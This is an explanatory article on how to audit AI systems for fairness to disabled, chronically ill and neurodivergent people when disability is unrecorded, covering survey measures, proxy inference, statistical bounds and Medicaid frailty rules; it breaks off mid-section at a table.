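# Testing AI systems for fairness to disabled, chronically ill and neurodivergent people when their status is not recorded

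## Why an ordinary fairness test misses disability

A fairness test checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats one group of people worse than another. The system might pick out promising job candidates, decide who gets a loan, or recognise faces and speech on a phone. Researchers developed these tests mostly for race and sex, and they work poorly for disability. Disability covers any lasting impairment or health condition that, together with barriers around the person, limits what the person can do. It includes chronic illness and neurodivergence, which is a way of thinking, attending or communicating that differs from the statistical norm, such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia. An evaluator's data usually don't record whether a person has any of these conditions.

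### What a group test compares

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, half of each group could do it well, and a screening tool selects some applicants for interview.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Sent to interview | 40 | 30 |
| Able to do the job | 50 | 50 |
| Able, and sent to interview | 35 | 20 |
| Unable, but sent to interview | 5 | 10 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here 40% for men and 30% for women, a gap of 10 percentage points. Error rates also take account of whether applicants could do the job. The tool sends on 70% of the capable men (35 of 50) but only 40% of the capable women (20 of 50). Among applicants who could not do the job, it wrongly sends on 10% of the men and 20% of the women. The gap in selection is smaller than the 30-point gap among capable applicants because the women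 the tool wrongly sends on partly offset the capable women it rejects. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, uses the standard names "demographic parity" for the comparison of selection rates and "equalized odds" for the larger of the two gaps in error rates.

Both calculations need a column recording whether each person is a man or a woman. Without it, the evaluator knows only that 70 of 200 people got an interview, which is consistent with perfect equality and also with a tool that never advances a woman.

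Tomar writes that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to provide it, or the records are inconsistent. In Tomar's experiments on US census survey data, hiding race and sex labels changed the recommended bias-correction method in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with every label present and a new random seed changed it in 54%. This result is less reassuring for disability, because Tomar hid the labels only from the correction methods and used the full set for the evaluation. Evaluators interested in disability rarely have a full set of labels.

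### Nobody wrote it down

Disability is usually an unrecorded attribute, meaning a characteristic that matters for fairness but does not appear in the evaluator's data. Sometimes this is because employers are not allowed to ask. In the United States, they may not ask job applicants about disability before making an offer, according to *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Medical Questions & Examinations* from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law. Federal contractors used to be an exception because they had to invite applicants to disclose a disability, but the U.S. Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) ended that duty.

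Where employers do ask, people often don't disclose a disability, and they have reason not to. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018) cites a field experiment in which cover letters that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. One disabled man who wrote to the U.S. Department of Labor in support of its rule change said the contractors' data was unreliable because many people with non-obvious disabilities, including him, often chose not to disclose them.

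It is hard to estimate how many workers do not disclose their status to their employer. The consultancy BCG notes that employers typically count 4% to 7% of their staff as disabled, whereas about 25% of the nearly 28,000 employees it surveyed in 16 countries said they had a disability or a health condition that limits a major life activity. Other surveys suggest that disclosure is much more common. Fortune (2024) reported that 78% of the disabled, chronically ill and neurodivergent workers in a 10,000-person Deloitte survey had told their human resources department, and Signal49 Research's *Supporting Employees with Disabilities* reports that 70.7% of employed disabled people had told their current employer.

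These figures are inconsistent, because if a quarter of staff are disabled and three quarters of those have told their employer, company records should show nearly 20%. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from surveys that define disability differently. Another part may arise because what people tell a manager, for example when asking for a better chair, is never entered in a database. Disability:IN's *2025 Disability Index Report* (2025), from a nonprofit that advises companies on disability inclusion, describes formal self-identification as "drastically underreported". In all these surveys, people answered about jobs they already had, and job applicants have more to lose by disclosing a disability.

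Some people cannot disclose a condition because no doctor has diagnosed it. According to *Personality disorder diagnoses in UK Autistic people*, a study of health records, only a small proportion of autistic adults in the United Kingdom have a diagnosis, and those without one probably differ from those who have one. For instance, they may have fewer communication difficulties and be more likely to live independently.

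Which disabled people disclose matters more than how many do. Take 1,000 applicants, 100 of them disabled, and a system that selects 10% of the disabled applicants and 20% of the rest. The evaluator counts anyone who doesn't disclose a disability as non-disabled. If a random half of the disabled applicants disclose, the evaluator compares 10% with about 19.5% and finds nearly the whole gap. But suppose the system selects 18% of the half who disclose and 2% of the half who don't. The true gap is still 10 points, but the evaluator compares 18% with about 19% and finds a gap of only about one point.

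### No common feature

Even a perfect list of disabled applicants would not be enough, because disabled people differ so much from one another. A blind applicant who uses a screen reader and can work all day may share no symptom, tool or need with an applicant who can see the screen but has to stop after an hour because of chronic fatigue. Trewin points out that disability has many dimensions, varies in intensity and changes over time, and that one person can have several disabilities at once. Disability can even vary within a day. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, mention people with tremor, whose gestures may change with the timing of their medication.

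When disabled people are tested as one group, opposite needs can cancel out in the average. Guo and colleagues observe that people with intellectual disabilities may need a computer voice to speak more slowly than its default speed, while people with visual impairments may find the default too slow. The average preferred speed across both groups could match the default exactly, even though the default suits neither.

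Trewin considers it impractical to test every possible disability subgroup separately, since there will rarely be enough people in each or enough detail about them. Tomar's audit leaves out any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data. That is a sensible guard against chance results, but at a single employer it could exclude blind applicants, deaf applicants and wheelchair users altogether. Scarcity also affects the system being tested, because machine learning looks for patterns that many examples share and tends to treat rare ones as noise. Disability also takes so many forms and degrees that a developer cannot simply collect a balanced set of training examples, as one might for sex.

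### Traces in the data

Even when a dataset does not record disability, a person's disability can affect the data it does record. Many systems use the time a person takes on a task to judge whether the person is genuine. The puzzles that websites use to keep out bots do this, as do online labour markets trying to detect spammers. But Guo and colleagues note that people may take longer because they use a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) or a magnifier, or because they have dyslexia or a motor impairment. They add that speech recognition may fail on a voice altered by a speech disability, and that software that infers emotion may misread an autistic person's face. They present many of these effects as hypotheses for others to test.

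*Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) reviews 76 publications, most from 2019 to 2023, and some of the harms it describes are of this kind. Online marketplaces such as Etsy judge sellers by how quickly they reply and ship. Gig-work platforms may lower a worker's rating for turning down a task, even if the task was inaccessible. A gap in a job applicant's CV may be due to a year of medical treatment.

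A proxy is a recorded fact that suggests an unrecorded attribute. A system can act on a proxy without anyone intending it, and an evaluator can use the same proxy to look for the people affected.

### Trewin's thousand applicants

Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, illustrates the problem with an imaginary job opening. A thousand people apply, 50 of them disabled. Every applicant takes an online test of their knowledge of the field, and an AI system uses the results, résumés and application letters to suggest a shortlist of 20. Five applicants use assistive technology such as a screen reader or a magnifier, and they take a long time to answer because the test is not fully accessible. If the system treats slow answers as a sign of weak knowledge, it rejects all five, even though the employer doesn't know they are disabled and the system has no record of it.

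Many people's first idea for making a decision fair is to leave out the sensitive attribute, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness. A recruiter who doesn't know about a disability cannot consciously hold it against anyone, and Trewin grants that it can work in some situations. But this employer's data never included disability, and the five still lose their chance because their disability affects their response time, which the ranking uses. Dropping response time as well would help them, provided that the test lets them finish. Without a record of disability, the employer also cannot work out how disabled applicants fared.

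Recording disability status in a column might not have revealed the problem. Choosing 20 of 1,000 applicants is a selection rate of 2%. A shortlist with one of the 50 disabled applicants and 19 of the other 950 passes the group fairness test with no gap, because both groups are selected at 2%. The one place can go to any of the 45 disabled applicants who don't use assistive technology, while the assessment still shuts out the five who do.

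Looking at the five applicants separately hardly helps. Their selection rate is zero, but even if each had a fair 2% chance, all five would miss the shortlist about 90% of the time. The evaluator would need to see about 150 such applicants, all rejected, before the probability of that happening by chance fell below 5%. At five per vacancy, that would take 30 vacancies. Someone who took the test with a screen reader might find the fault in an afternoon. For reasons like this, some critics think group rates are the wrong tool for disability altogether.

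Trewin also considers individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes. An evaluator can check this without knowing who is disabled, by comparing applicants with similar experience and test scores. But the result depends on how the evaluator measures similarity. If the five scored badly because the test was hard to operate, they will look different from other applicants who know just as much, and their rejection will look fair.

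### Where the fault lies

Disability scholars have two broad answers to whether the problem lies in the five applicants or in the test. On the medical model, disability is a deficiency in a person's body or mind, to be diagnosed and if possible cured. On the social model, an impairment becomes a disability when the environment doesn't accommodate it, so an inaccessible test disables people whom an accessible one would not. The United Nations convention on disability rights, which Trewin follows, describes disability as an interaction between impairments and barriers.

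An evaluator following the medical model would find out who has a diagnosis and compare those people with everyone else. Under the social model, the evaluator would look for the barrier, and the "disabled group" may differ from one system to the next. Wang and colleagues object on such grounds to algorithms that detect disability, because using them assumes that data can reveal disability without the social and material context.

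Evaluators may also be testing for different kinds of harm. Unfair allocation means that a system gives some people less of something important, such as jobs, housing or medical care, as happens to Trewin's five. Poor performance means that a product works worse for some of its users. One wheelchair user quoted in the review by Wang and colleagues said that the face login on a Windows computer recognised their cat, but that they usually had to get down on the floor before it recognised them. Demeaning portrayal means that a system conveys something degrading about disabled people. In another of the review's examples, a user asked a chatbot why a character called Tom couldn't join his friends at basketball, and the chatbot answered that Tom was in a wheelchair.

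Selection rates are suited to studying allocation and error rates to studying performance, but studying portrayal generally requires someone to read and judge the output. Guo and colleagues think objective measurements could be enough to reveal bias in allocation and performance. Wang and colleagues are less hopeful about allocation, which they think depends on power relationships around the system that fairness metrics usually leave out. Only 10% of the 175 instances of harm in their review concerned allocation, but they warn against treating this as a real-world frequency because they favoured publications about individual users' experiences. One kind of harm can also lead to another. Software that misreads an autistic candidate's face is performing poorly, and if a hiring system relies on that reading, the candidate may not get the job.

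When the data doesn't record who is disabled, evaluators can test for fairness in four main ways. They can estimate who is disabled from recorded facts such as prescriptions or benefit claims, then compare outcomes between the estimated groups (proxy inference). They can recruit people who say they are disabled to try the system or supply test data (a self-identification panel). They can invent people with a stated or implied disability and use them as test input or as stand-ins for real respondents (synthetic personas). Or they can follow a system already in use and search its decisions, errors, appeals and complaints for signs of unequal harm (outcome monitoring).

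## Survey questions that each find a different disabled population

When disability status is not recorded, evaluators can ask people whether they are disabled. US studies that compared three of the several ways of asking found that each identified a substantially different set of people. Changing the question can therefore change the result of a fairness test even though the system stays the same.

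### Three ways to ask

Most US federal surveys use the ACS-6, six yes-or-no questions from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey. Many other countries use the Washington Group Short Set (WG-SS), six questions that a group of national statistical offices wrote for censuses. *Harmonizing Disability Data To Improve Disability Research And Policy* (Mont, Madans and colleagues, 2022) counts 111 countries that used the WG-SS in a census or survey between 2009 and 2021. Both sets ask what a person has difficulty doing, and neither contains the word "disability". The table shortens the wording slightly.

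| | ACS-6 | WG-SS |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Blind, or serious difficulty seeing even with glasses | Difficulty seeing, even with glasses |
| Hearing | Deaf, or serious difficulty hearing | Difficulty hearing, even with a hearing aid |
| Movement | Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | Difficulty walking or climbing steps |
| Thinking | Serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or deciding because of a condition | Difficulty remembering or concentrating |
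| Self-care | Difficulty bathing or dressing | Difficulty washing all over or dressing |
| Sixth question | Difficulty doing errands alone because of a condition | Difficulty communicating in one's usual language |
| Possible answers | Yes; no | No difficulty; some; a lot; cannot do it at all |
| Who counts as disabled | Anyone with at least one "yes" | Anyone with at least one "a lot" or "cannot do it at all" |

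The scoring matters more than the small differences in wording. Someone who has "some difficulty" with all six activities counts as non-disabled on the WG-SS.

A survey can also ask people directly whether they are disabled. Rennane and Morris (2025), in *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability*, used the question "Do you consider yourself to be a person with a disability?" and counted everyone who said yes. The Washington Group's *Most Commonly Asked Questions* gives two reasons for avoiding the word "disability": its meaning varies even among people who share a culture, and in some cultures it carries shame.

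### How far the groups overlap

Rennane and Morris used all three methods with the same people, who were members of the Understanding America Study. They describe this online panel as nationally representative but don't explain how it recruits its members. Members answered the ACS-6 in April 2023 and the other questions that June. About 7,950 people took both surveys, and the figures below cover those aged 18 to 69.

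| Share of adults | ACS-6 | WG-SS |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled according to the six questions | nearly 20% | about 10% |
| Disabled according to the six questions and by their own account | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| Disabled by their own account only | 5.8% | 11% |
| Disabled on either measure | 26% | 21% |

About 18% of adults said they were disabled when asked directly. The WG-SS missed almost two thirds of them, and the ACS-6 missed a third. About 40% of the people the ACS-6 identified did not consider themselves disabled, and the most common difficulty in this group was with memory. The people identified only by the direct question mostly reported physical disabilities. Rennane and Morris suggest that many of them have back problems, chronic fatigue, or conditions that come and go or that they manage well.

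These differences would affect a test of fairness in employment. Among people who called themselves disabled but whom the WG-SS missed, 32% had a job. Among those whom the WG-SS found but who didn't call themselves disabled, 62% had one. Combining the published figures gives an employment rate of about 28% for people who say they are disabled, 34% for those the WG-SS finds and 37% for those the ACS-6 finds. These rates differ because each question finds different people, not because employers behaved differently. People who can't find or keep work may become more likely to think of themselves as disabled, which could partly explain the gap. If so, whether people say they are disabled depends on the outcome the evaluator wants to study.

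Even the same questions give different disability rates in different surveys. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), by an economist at the US Social Security Administration, reports that the ACS-6 identified 11.1% of people aged 18 to 64 as disabled in the 2023 American Community Survey but 16.2% in a 2020 survey on drug use and health. The surveys are from different years, and people may also be more willing to report difficulties in a survey about health.

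### Whom each question misses

To find out whom a question misses, researchers need a sample of people identified as disabled by another measure. Hall, Goddard and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,916 adults for *Counting everyone* through more than eighty disability, chronic illness and mental health organisations, conferences and meetings. Participants had to answer yes to at least one ACS-6 question or to a broad question about whether they had any health condition, mental health condition or disability lasting six months or more.

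The ACS-6 missed 17.8% of participants who gave mental illness as their main condition and 15.5% of those who gave chronic illness, but only 0.7% (one person) of those with a sensory disability. One would expect this pattern from the questions, which mention sight and hearing but not pain, fatigue or mood.

Asking people whether they identify as disabled did no better for mental illness, missing 19.3%. The broad question missed only 1.7%, but this comparison favours it because people could enter the survey only through that question or the ACS-6, so the sample excluded anyone both would miss. Recruitment through disability organisations' mailing lists also affected the results on identity, since people on those lists have usually grown used to the word "disabled". Over 90% of participants identified as disabled, compared with about 60% of the people identified by the ACS-6 in Rennane and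 Morris's panel.

The WG-SS did much worse in an earlier survey of 2,164 working-age adults, all of whom had said they had a condition that affected their daily activities or required special equipment. Hall, Kurth and colleagues (2022) recruited them for *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability* through more than seventy organisations and through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The ACS-6 missed 19.5% of them and the WG-SS missed 43.1%. The WG-SS missed only 4.4% when "some difficulty" was counted as a disability, so most of its misses came from the cut-off rather than the six questions.

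A lower cut-off also brings in more people with mild or passing difficulties, and neither survey can measure how many, because everyone in the samples was disabled. One reason for concern is an analysis of another Census Bureau survey, cited by Hall and colleagues, in which more than half of the people who said yes to an ACS-6 question did so inconsistently over time.

In *Comparative performance of disability measures*, Landes, Hall and colleagues (2025) used the National Health Interview Survey, for which Census Bureau staff interview a national sample of households, instead of recruiting through disability organisations. From the 2010–2018 data, they selected adults who said their activities were limited and named as the cause one of eight conditions that clearly count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law against disability discrimination. The table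 gives the share of these adults that each set of questions found.

| Cause of the limitation | ACS-6 | WG-SS |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 94.4% | 67.5% |
| Vision | 91.4% | 65.5% |
| Intellectual disability | 88.9% | 50.9% |
| Other developmental disability | 83.0% | 51.9% |
| Birth defect | 82.5% | 50.8% |
| Diabetes | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Depression, anxiety or emotional problem | 80.3% | 46.1% |
| Cancer | 74.3% | 46.7% |

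Most respondents answered only one of the two sets of questions, but the results were similar among those who answered both. Hall co-wrote all three of these studies, which argue for broader federal questions. Rennane and Morris, who did not work on them, also found that the WG-SS identifies far fewer disabled people than the ACS-6.

Landes and colleagues left out people whose condition didn't limit their activities. The Social Security economist included them and found that the ACS-6 performed much worse, identifying fewer than 40% of people aged 18 to 64 who had ever had cancer, diabetes, epilepsy or major depression. Adding those four conditions to the definition would raise the disability rate for that age group from 11% to roughly 27%. The law supports the wider definition because Congress extended the law in 2008 to impairments of bodily functions, and it also protects people with a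 past disability.

Whether a fairness test needs to include these people depends on the system. Someone who has recovered from cancer probably types and speaks like anyone else, so a speech recogniser is unlikely to treat them differently, but a CV screener might penalise the year they spent in treatment. A more worrying gap for hiring tests is that about 30% of people who had difficulty working or using their hands answered no to every ACS-6 question. Neither set asks about hands, even though tremor or arthritis can slow someone down in any timed online test.

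The questions are also too broad to identify particular conditions. In *Disability Diagnoses Identified by the American Community Survey 6-Question Sequence*, Ne'eman (2026) studied 13,341 people whom the ACS-6 had identified in a nationally representative household survey. Respondents could name up to three conditions that caused their difficulties. Of those who reported serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or deciding, about 20% named anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, 20% ADHD and 18% depression. Only 7.3% named autism and 2.8% an intellectual disability. If an evaluator used this question to test how a system treats autistic people, most of the people in the test would not be autistic.

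### Which question suits a fairness test

Hall and Landes want surveys to find as many disabled people as possible, whereas Ne'eman thinks researchers should stop looking for a single disabled population and choose a group to suit each research question. On this view, the WG-SS has an advantage over yes-or-no questions, because its four possible answers let researchers change the cut-off for counting someone as disabled after the survey is done.

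Mont and colleagues, who favour the WG-SS as a common standard, say the cut-off should depend on the purpose. A government deciding who needs services to survive can use a strict cut-off, but civil rights law needs the broadest measure, since people can face discrimination over an impairment that hardly limits them. Fairness tests are meant to detect discrimination, so by this reasoning the official WG-SS cut-off is too strict for them.

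In 2023 the Census Bureau proposed replacing the ACS-6 with a version of the WG-SS. The Bureau's own testing indicated that the change would have cut the estimated number of disabled people by about 42%. It shelved the plan in February 2024 after protests from disability groups. Disability Scoop's *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions* (2024) quotes the Bureau's director promising not to change the questions in 2025 and 2026.

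The health survey that Landes and colleagues used is now due to shrink by about half. According to ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026), the cuts officials have proposed include questions on memory, fatigue, walking, and the use of hearing aids and wheelchairs. Some researchers and advocates estimate that the shorter survey could misclassify up to a quarter of wheelchair users and over a third of blind or deaf people as non-disabled. Officials expect the final cuts to be milder than earlier proposals. If they aren't, evaluators will lose one of the few national benchmarks for checking their own figures.

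### How an average can hide harm

Suppose a hiring system selects 30% of non-disabled applicants, and an evaluator has identified all 1,000 disabled applicants, who fall into three groups.

| Disabled applicants | Number | Selection rate | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chronic illness | 600 | 32% | 192 |
| With a mobility impairment | 300 | 31% | 93 |
| Screen-reader users | 100 | 10% | 10 |
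| All | 1,000 | 29.5% | 295 |

Screen-reader users are a third as likely to be selected as non-disabled applicants, but the system looks fair because the gap between disabled and non-disabled applicants overall is half a percentage point. At the non-disabled rate of 30%, the system would have selected 30 screen-reader users instead of 10. The other 900 disabled applicants received 15 more places than they would have at that rate, which offsets most of the loss.

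If the evaluator's question misses half the people with a chronic illness, roughly as the WG-SS does for diabetes, and identifies everyone else, the disabled group shrinks to 700, of whom the system selected 199, or 28.4%. The measured gap more than triples, to about 1.6 points, only because the question missed some of the applicants who were doing well. Both measured gaps are far smaller than the 20-point gap that screen-reader users face.

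### How many applicants a test needs

The evaluator could look at screen-reader users separately, but there have to be enough of them. Suppose the true selection rates are 30% for non-disabled applicants and 20% for some subgroup. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when no difference exists. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly

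(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The first bracket reflects the 5% risk and the 80% chance, and the second reflects the random variation in the two groups' results. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small gap requires a large sample. For example, telling 30% from 25% takes about 1,250 people per group.

If the subgroup makes up 1% of applicants, finding 290 of its members takes about 29,000 applicants. Comparing the subgroup with all the other applicants, instead of an equally small sample of them, reduces the requirement to about 155 members, or 15,500 applicants, which is still more than most employers see for one kind of job. If the survey question finds only two thirds of the subgroup, about the share the WG-SS found for vision, the requirement rises to around 23,000 applicants.

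Larger gaps can be detected with fewer people. Telling 30% from 10% takes only about 60 people per group, so the 100 screen-reader users in the example would be enough if they had been recorded as screen-reader users. A single tick-box for "disabled" would not identify them, and neither would the ACS-6 or the WG-SS, which have questions about sight but not about the software a person uses.

### The case for collecting the data anyway

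In *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data*, published by the US digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor (2024) argue that organisations should collect disability data wherever they already collect data on age, race or gender. They point out that when a dataset omits disability, developers can't test in advance how a system will treat disabled people, and when someone reports harm, nobody can establish whether it is an isolated case or whether a later fix worked. They consider audits without such data "minimally useful".

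Many people won't answer survey questions about disability. In one study, 64% of adults had a health condition or impairment, but only 12% identified as disabled. Some people fear discrimination, some feel they are not "disabled enough" to claim the label, and some are still grieving after becoming disabled late in life. Many surveys also leave out people in group homes and prisons, and blind people can't fill in a questionnaire that doesn't work with a screen reader.

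Inaccessible surveys are especially damaging to a fairness test. An employer whose hiring test doesn't work with a screen reader may well send out a survey that doesn't either, and the people the hiring test harms will then be missing from the data used to check for that harm.

The National Disability Rights Network's *Make It Count* (2026) describes a meeting at which advocates and researchers identified much the same obstacles to counting disabled people in the census: inaccessible forms, fear of discrimination and mistrust of the government. A British questionnaire for benefit claimants also drew too few answers, so these obstacles are not limited to the United States. Evaluators can avoid some of them by recruiting volunteers who are already willing to say they are disabled, but the results for volunteers may not match those for a system's ordinary users.

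Aboulafia and colleagues reply that incomplete data may still be better than none, and that organisations should improve their methods as they go. This is reasonable if evaluators use the data to look for problems, but riskier if they use it to declare a system fair, because the people who don't answer may be the ones the system treats worst.

To protect people who answer, the report recommends collecting only what a project needs, using it only for the agreed purpose, and deleting it afterwards. These safeguards are hard to reconcile with the need for detail. Recording only that an applicant is disabled reveals little about them, but is nearly useless for finding the fault in the example. Recording that they use a screen reader would expose the fault, but might identify them at a small firm.

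In American hiring, the proposal also conflicts with the general rule that employers may not ask applicants about disability before making an offer. An exception for affirmative action allows employers to invite applicants to identify themselves voluntarily. If an employer instead waits until it has made an offer, the answers won't cover the disabled applicants its system rejected.

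## Inferring disability from medical claims: the Medicaid frailty rules

An evaluator who cannot ask people whether they are disabled may still be able to infer it from records such as prescriptions or insurance claims, a method called proxy inference. The result depends on how often the records are wrong, and on whether disabled people who go undetected fare differently from those who are identified. Researchers worked out most of the mathematics for race, which American lenders and regulators often have to estimate.

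### Estimating race from a name and address

US lenders generally may not record the race of applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans, but the law forbids them to discriminate by race. Many evaluators therefore estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG starts with the racial mix of the applicant's neighbourhood and adjusts it for how common the applicant's surname is in each racial group. Suppose a neighbourhood is half Black and half white, and the surname is twice as common among Black people as among white people. The odds that the applicant is Black start at 1 to 1, and the surname doubles them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

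The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used BISG in a case over car loans against Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that the method exaggerated racial gaps. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) traced the exaggeration to the common practice of choosing a probability threshold, such as 80%, and treating everyone above it as a certain member of the group. The paper gives an example with two neighbourhoods and a lender that looks only at income.

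| | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 70 | 30 | All |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 30 | 70 | None |

The lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. With a threshold of 50%, the evaluator counts everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as A and everyone in the low-income one as B, so the gap appears to be 100 points. This puts 60 of the 200 applicants in the wrong group. The errors correlate with the lender's decisions, because the lender approved every B applicant counted as A and refused every A applicant counted as B.

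Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead. Each applicant in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B, and the estimated gap is the correct 40 points. Weighting works here because the lender treats neighbours from both groups alike. If the lender also favoured A applicants over their B neighbours, weighting would understate the gap, because it assumes that both groups have the same approval rate within a neighbourhood.

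Both errors appeared in about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Mortgage records include the applicant's race, so Chen and colleagues could check their estimates. They estimated race from the address alone because the public records omit surnames. Thresholds overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Among Black applicants, a threshold mainly identifies those in mostly Black areas, who had lower approval rates than those elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left out of the comparison from 6.5% to 63%.

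A threshold applied to medical records would have a similar effect. It would pick out people with many claims, who probably differ in health, income and work history from disabled people who seldom see a doctor.

### What combined records cannot reveal

An evaluator using proxies usually has two datasets, one with the system's decisions and the proxies, and the other with the proxies and people's true group. The evaluator cannot match individuals across the two. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that such data generally cannot determine the gap between groups, however many people they cover.

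Suppose 100 job applicants have the same prescription history. A health survey shows that 60% of people with this history are disabled, and the employer's records show that it interviewed 70 of the 100. These figures are consistent with disabled applicants having an interview rate 50 percentage points lower than the others, if the employer interviewed all 40 non-disabled applicants and 30 of the 60 disabled ones. They are also consistent with a rate 75 points higher, if it interviewed all 60 disabled applicants and 10 of the 40 others.

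In general, if a share *d* of people with a given proxy value are disabled and the system selects a share *s* of them, the share who are both disabled and selected lies between

max(0, *d* + *s* − 1) and min(*d*, *s*).

Kallus and colleagues calculate these limits for every value of the proxy and combine them into a lowest and highest possible gap for the whole population. They tested this method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and all included zero, so the evaluator couldn't have said whether a gap existed.

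Strong proxies narrow the range of possible disparities. In data on 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, Kallus and colleagues used genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose. The range was narrow enough to show that a dosing algorithm correctly predicted the need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others. Few disabilities have a marker this informative in the records an employer or lender holds.

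The range also shrinks when the proxies predict the system's decision. This could help with automated systems, because an evaluator who has every input the system uses can predict its decisions exactly. Chen and colleagues point out that weighting is then free of bias. But the evaluator still needs a second dataset that records the same inputs alongside people's true group. For a timed hiring test, that would mean finding people who have taken the test and stated whether they are disabled.

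### Labels for one person in a hundred

Knowing the true group of even a small sample of people can help a great deal. Elzayn, Black and colleagues tested this in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, using voter records from six southern US states where voters had reported their race. In each state they took 150,000 voters, kept the recorded race of only 1,500, and estimated everyone else's from names and addresses. They then measured racial gaps in a model that predicted who would vote.

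Their method estimates the gap in two ways, using the weighted estimate that Chen and colleagues propose and the slope of a line relating the model's predictions to each person's estimated probability of being Black. The weighted estimate is off if predictions still vary with race among people with the same estimated probability, and the slope is off if predictions still vary with the estimated probability among people of the same race. When these two remaining relationships have the same sign, the true gap must lie between the two estimates. The evaluator uses the 1,500 labelled voters to check that the signs match.

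The resulting ranges were on average 3.8 times, and up to 5.5 times, narrower than those from the method of Kallus and colleagues. They almost always showed which group did worse, whereas the older method could not rule out any gap from 50 points in one direction to 50 points in the other.

For disability, the labels are hard to get. If 20% of people are disabled, a random sample of 1,500 would include about 300 disabled people, enough to check the two relationships for disability as a whole. If 1% of people use a screen reader, the sample would include only about 15 of them. The sample also has to represent everyone the system judges, including people who are reluctant to disclose a disability.

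### How errors shrink a gap

Many evaluators simply sort people into "probably disabled" and "probably not". Two numbers describe how well this works. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people identified by the proxy who really are disabled, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of the remaining people who really are not. Let *d* be the system's selection rate for disabled people and *n* its rate for non-disabled people. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to the outcome within each true group, the evaluator sees these rates:

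- people the proxy identifies: PPV × *d* + (1 − PPV) × *n*
- everyone else: NPV × *n* + (1 − NPV) × *d*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

observed gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap.

A perfect proxy has a PPV and NPV of 1, so the evaluator sees the whole gap. If both are 0.8, a 10-point gap looks like 6 points. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reaches an equivalent result: the error in the measured gap grows with both the true gap and the proxy's error rates.

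The formula depends on the condition about errors, which requires that disabled people the proxy misses have the same selection rate as those it finds, and that non-disabled people it wrongly flags have the same rate as those it doesn't flag. In the example with two neighbourhoods, PPV and NPV are both 0.7, so the formula predicts that the true gap of 40 points will be measured as 16. The measured gap was 100 points because the errors were closely related to who got a loan.

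### Who counts as medically frail

To use the formula for disability, an auditor must know how accurately records identify disabled people. Some evidence comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A 2025 law requires states, by January 2027, to make many adults work, study or volunteer, typically for 80 hours a month, to keep their coverage. The law exempts people who are "medically frail", and states use insurance claims to find them. States therefore infer disability from claims much as a fairness auditor would, although their purpose is to decide who is exempt.

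*Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (Basu and Berkowitz, 2026) estimates how many disabled people the rules of 17 states would find. Most of the states had sought permission to impose work requirements before the national law, and three others served as a comparison. The rules differ widely. Florida recognises 5 broad families of diagnoses, requires a doctor's certificate, and exempts only people who have trouble with at least two everyday activities, while California recognises 13 and searches records automatically.

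The study is a simulation and did not use anyone's actual claims. It started with 75,043 adults on Medicaid who had answered the ACS-6 questions about difficulties such as seeing or walking. For each person who reported a difficulty, the model simulated whether the state's list would cover a matching diagnosis, whether that diagnosis would appear in claims, and, where the state required it, whether the person would get a doctor's certificate. The table shows the rules' sensitivity, which is the share of disabled adults they identified.

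| | Existing rules | Redesigned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 states | 31.4% | 45.6% |
| Lowest state | 14.3% | 40.7% |
| Highest state | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| White enrollees | 39.1% | 53.4% |
| Hispanic enrollees | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native enrollees | 27.5% | 47.1% |
| Black enrollees | 26.2% | 41.9% |

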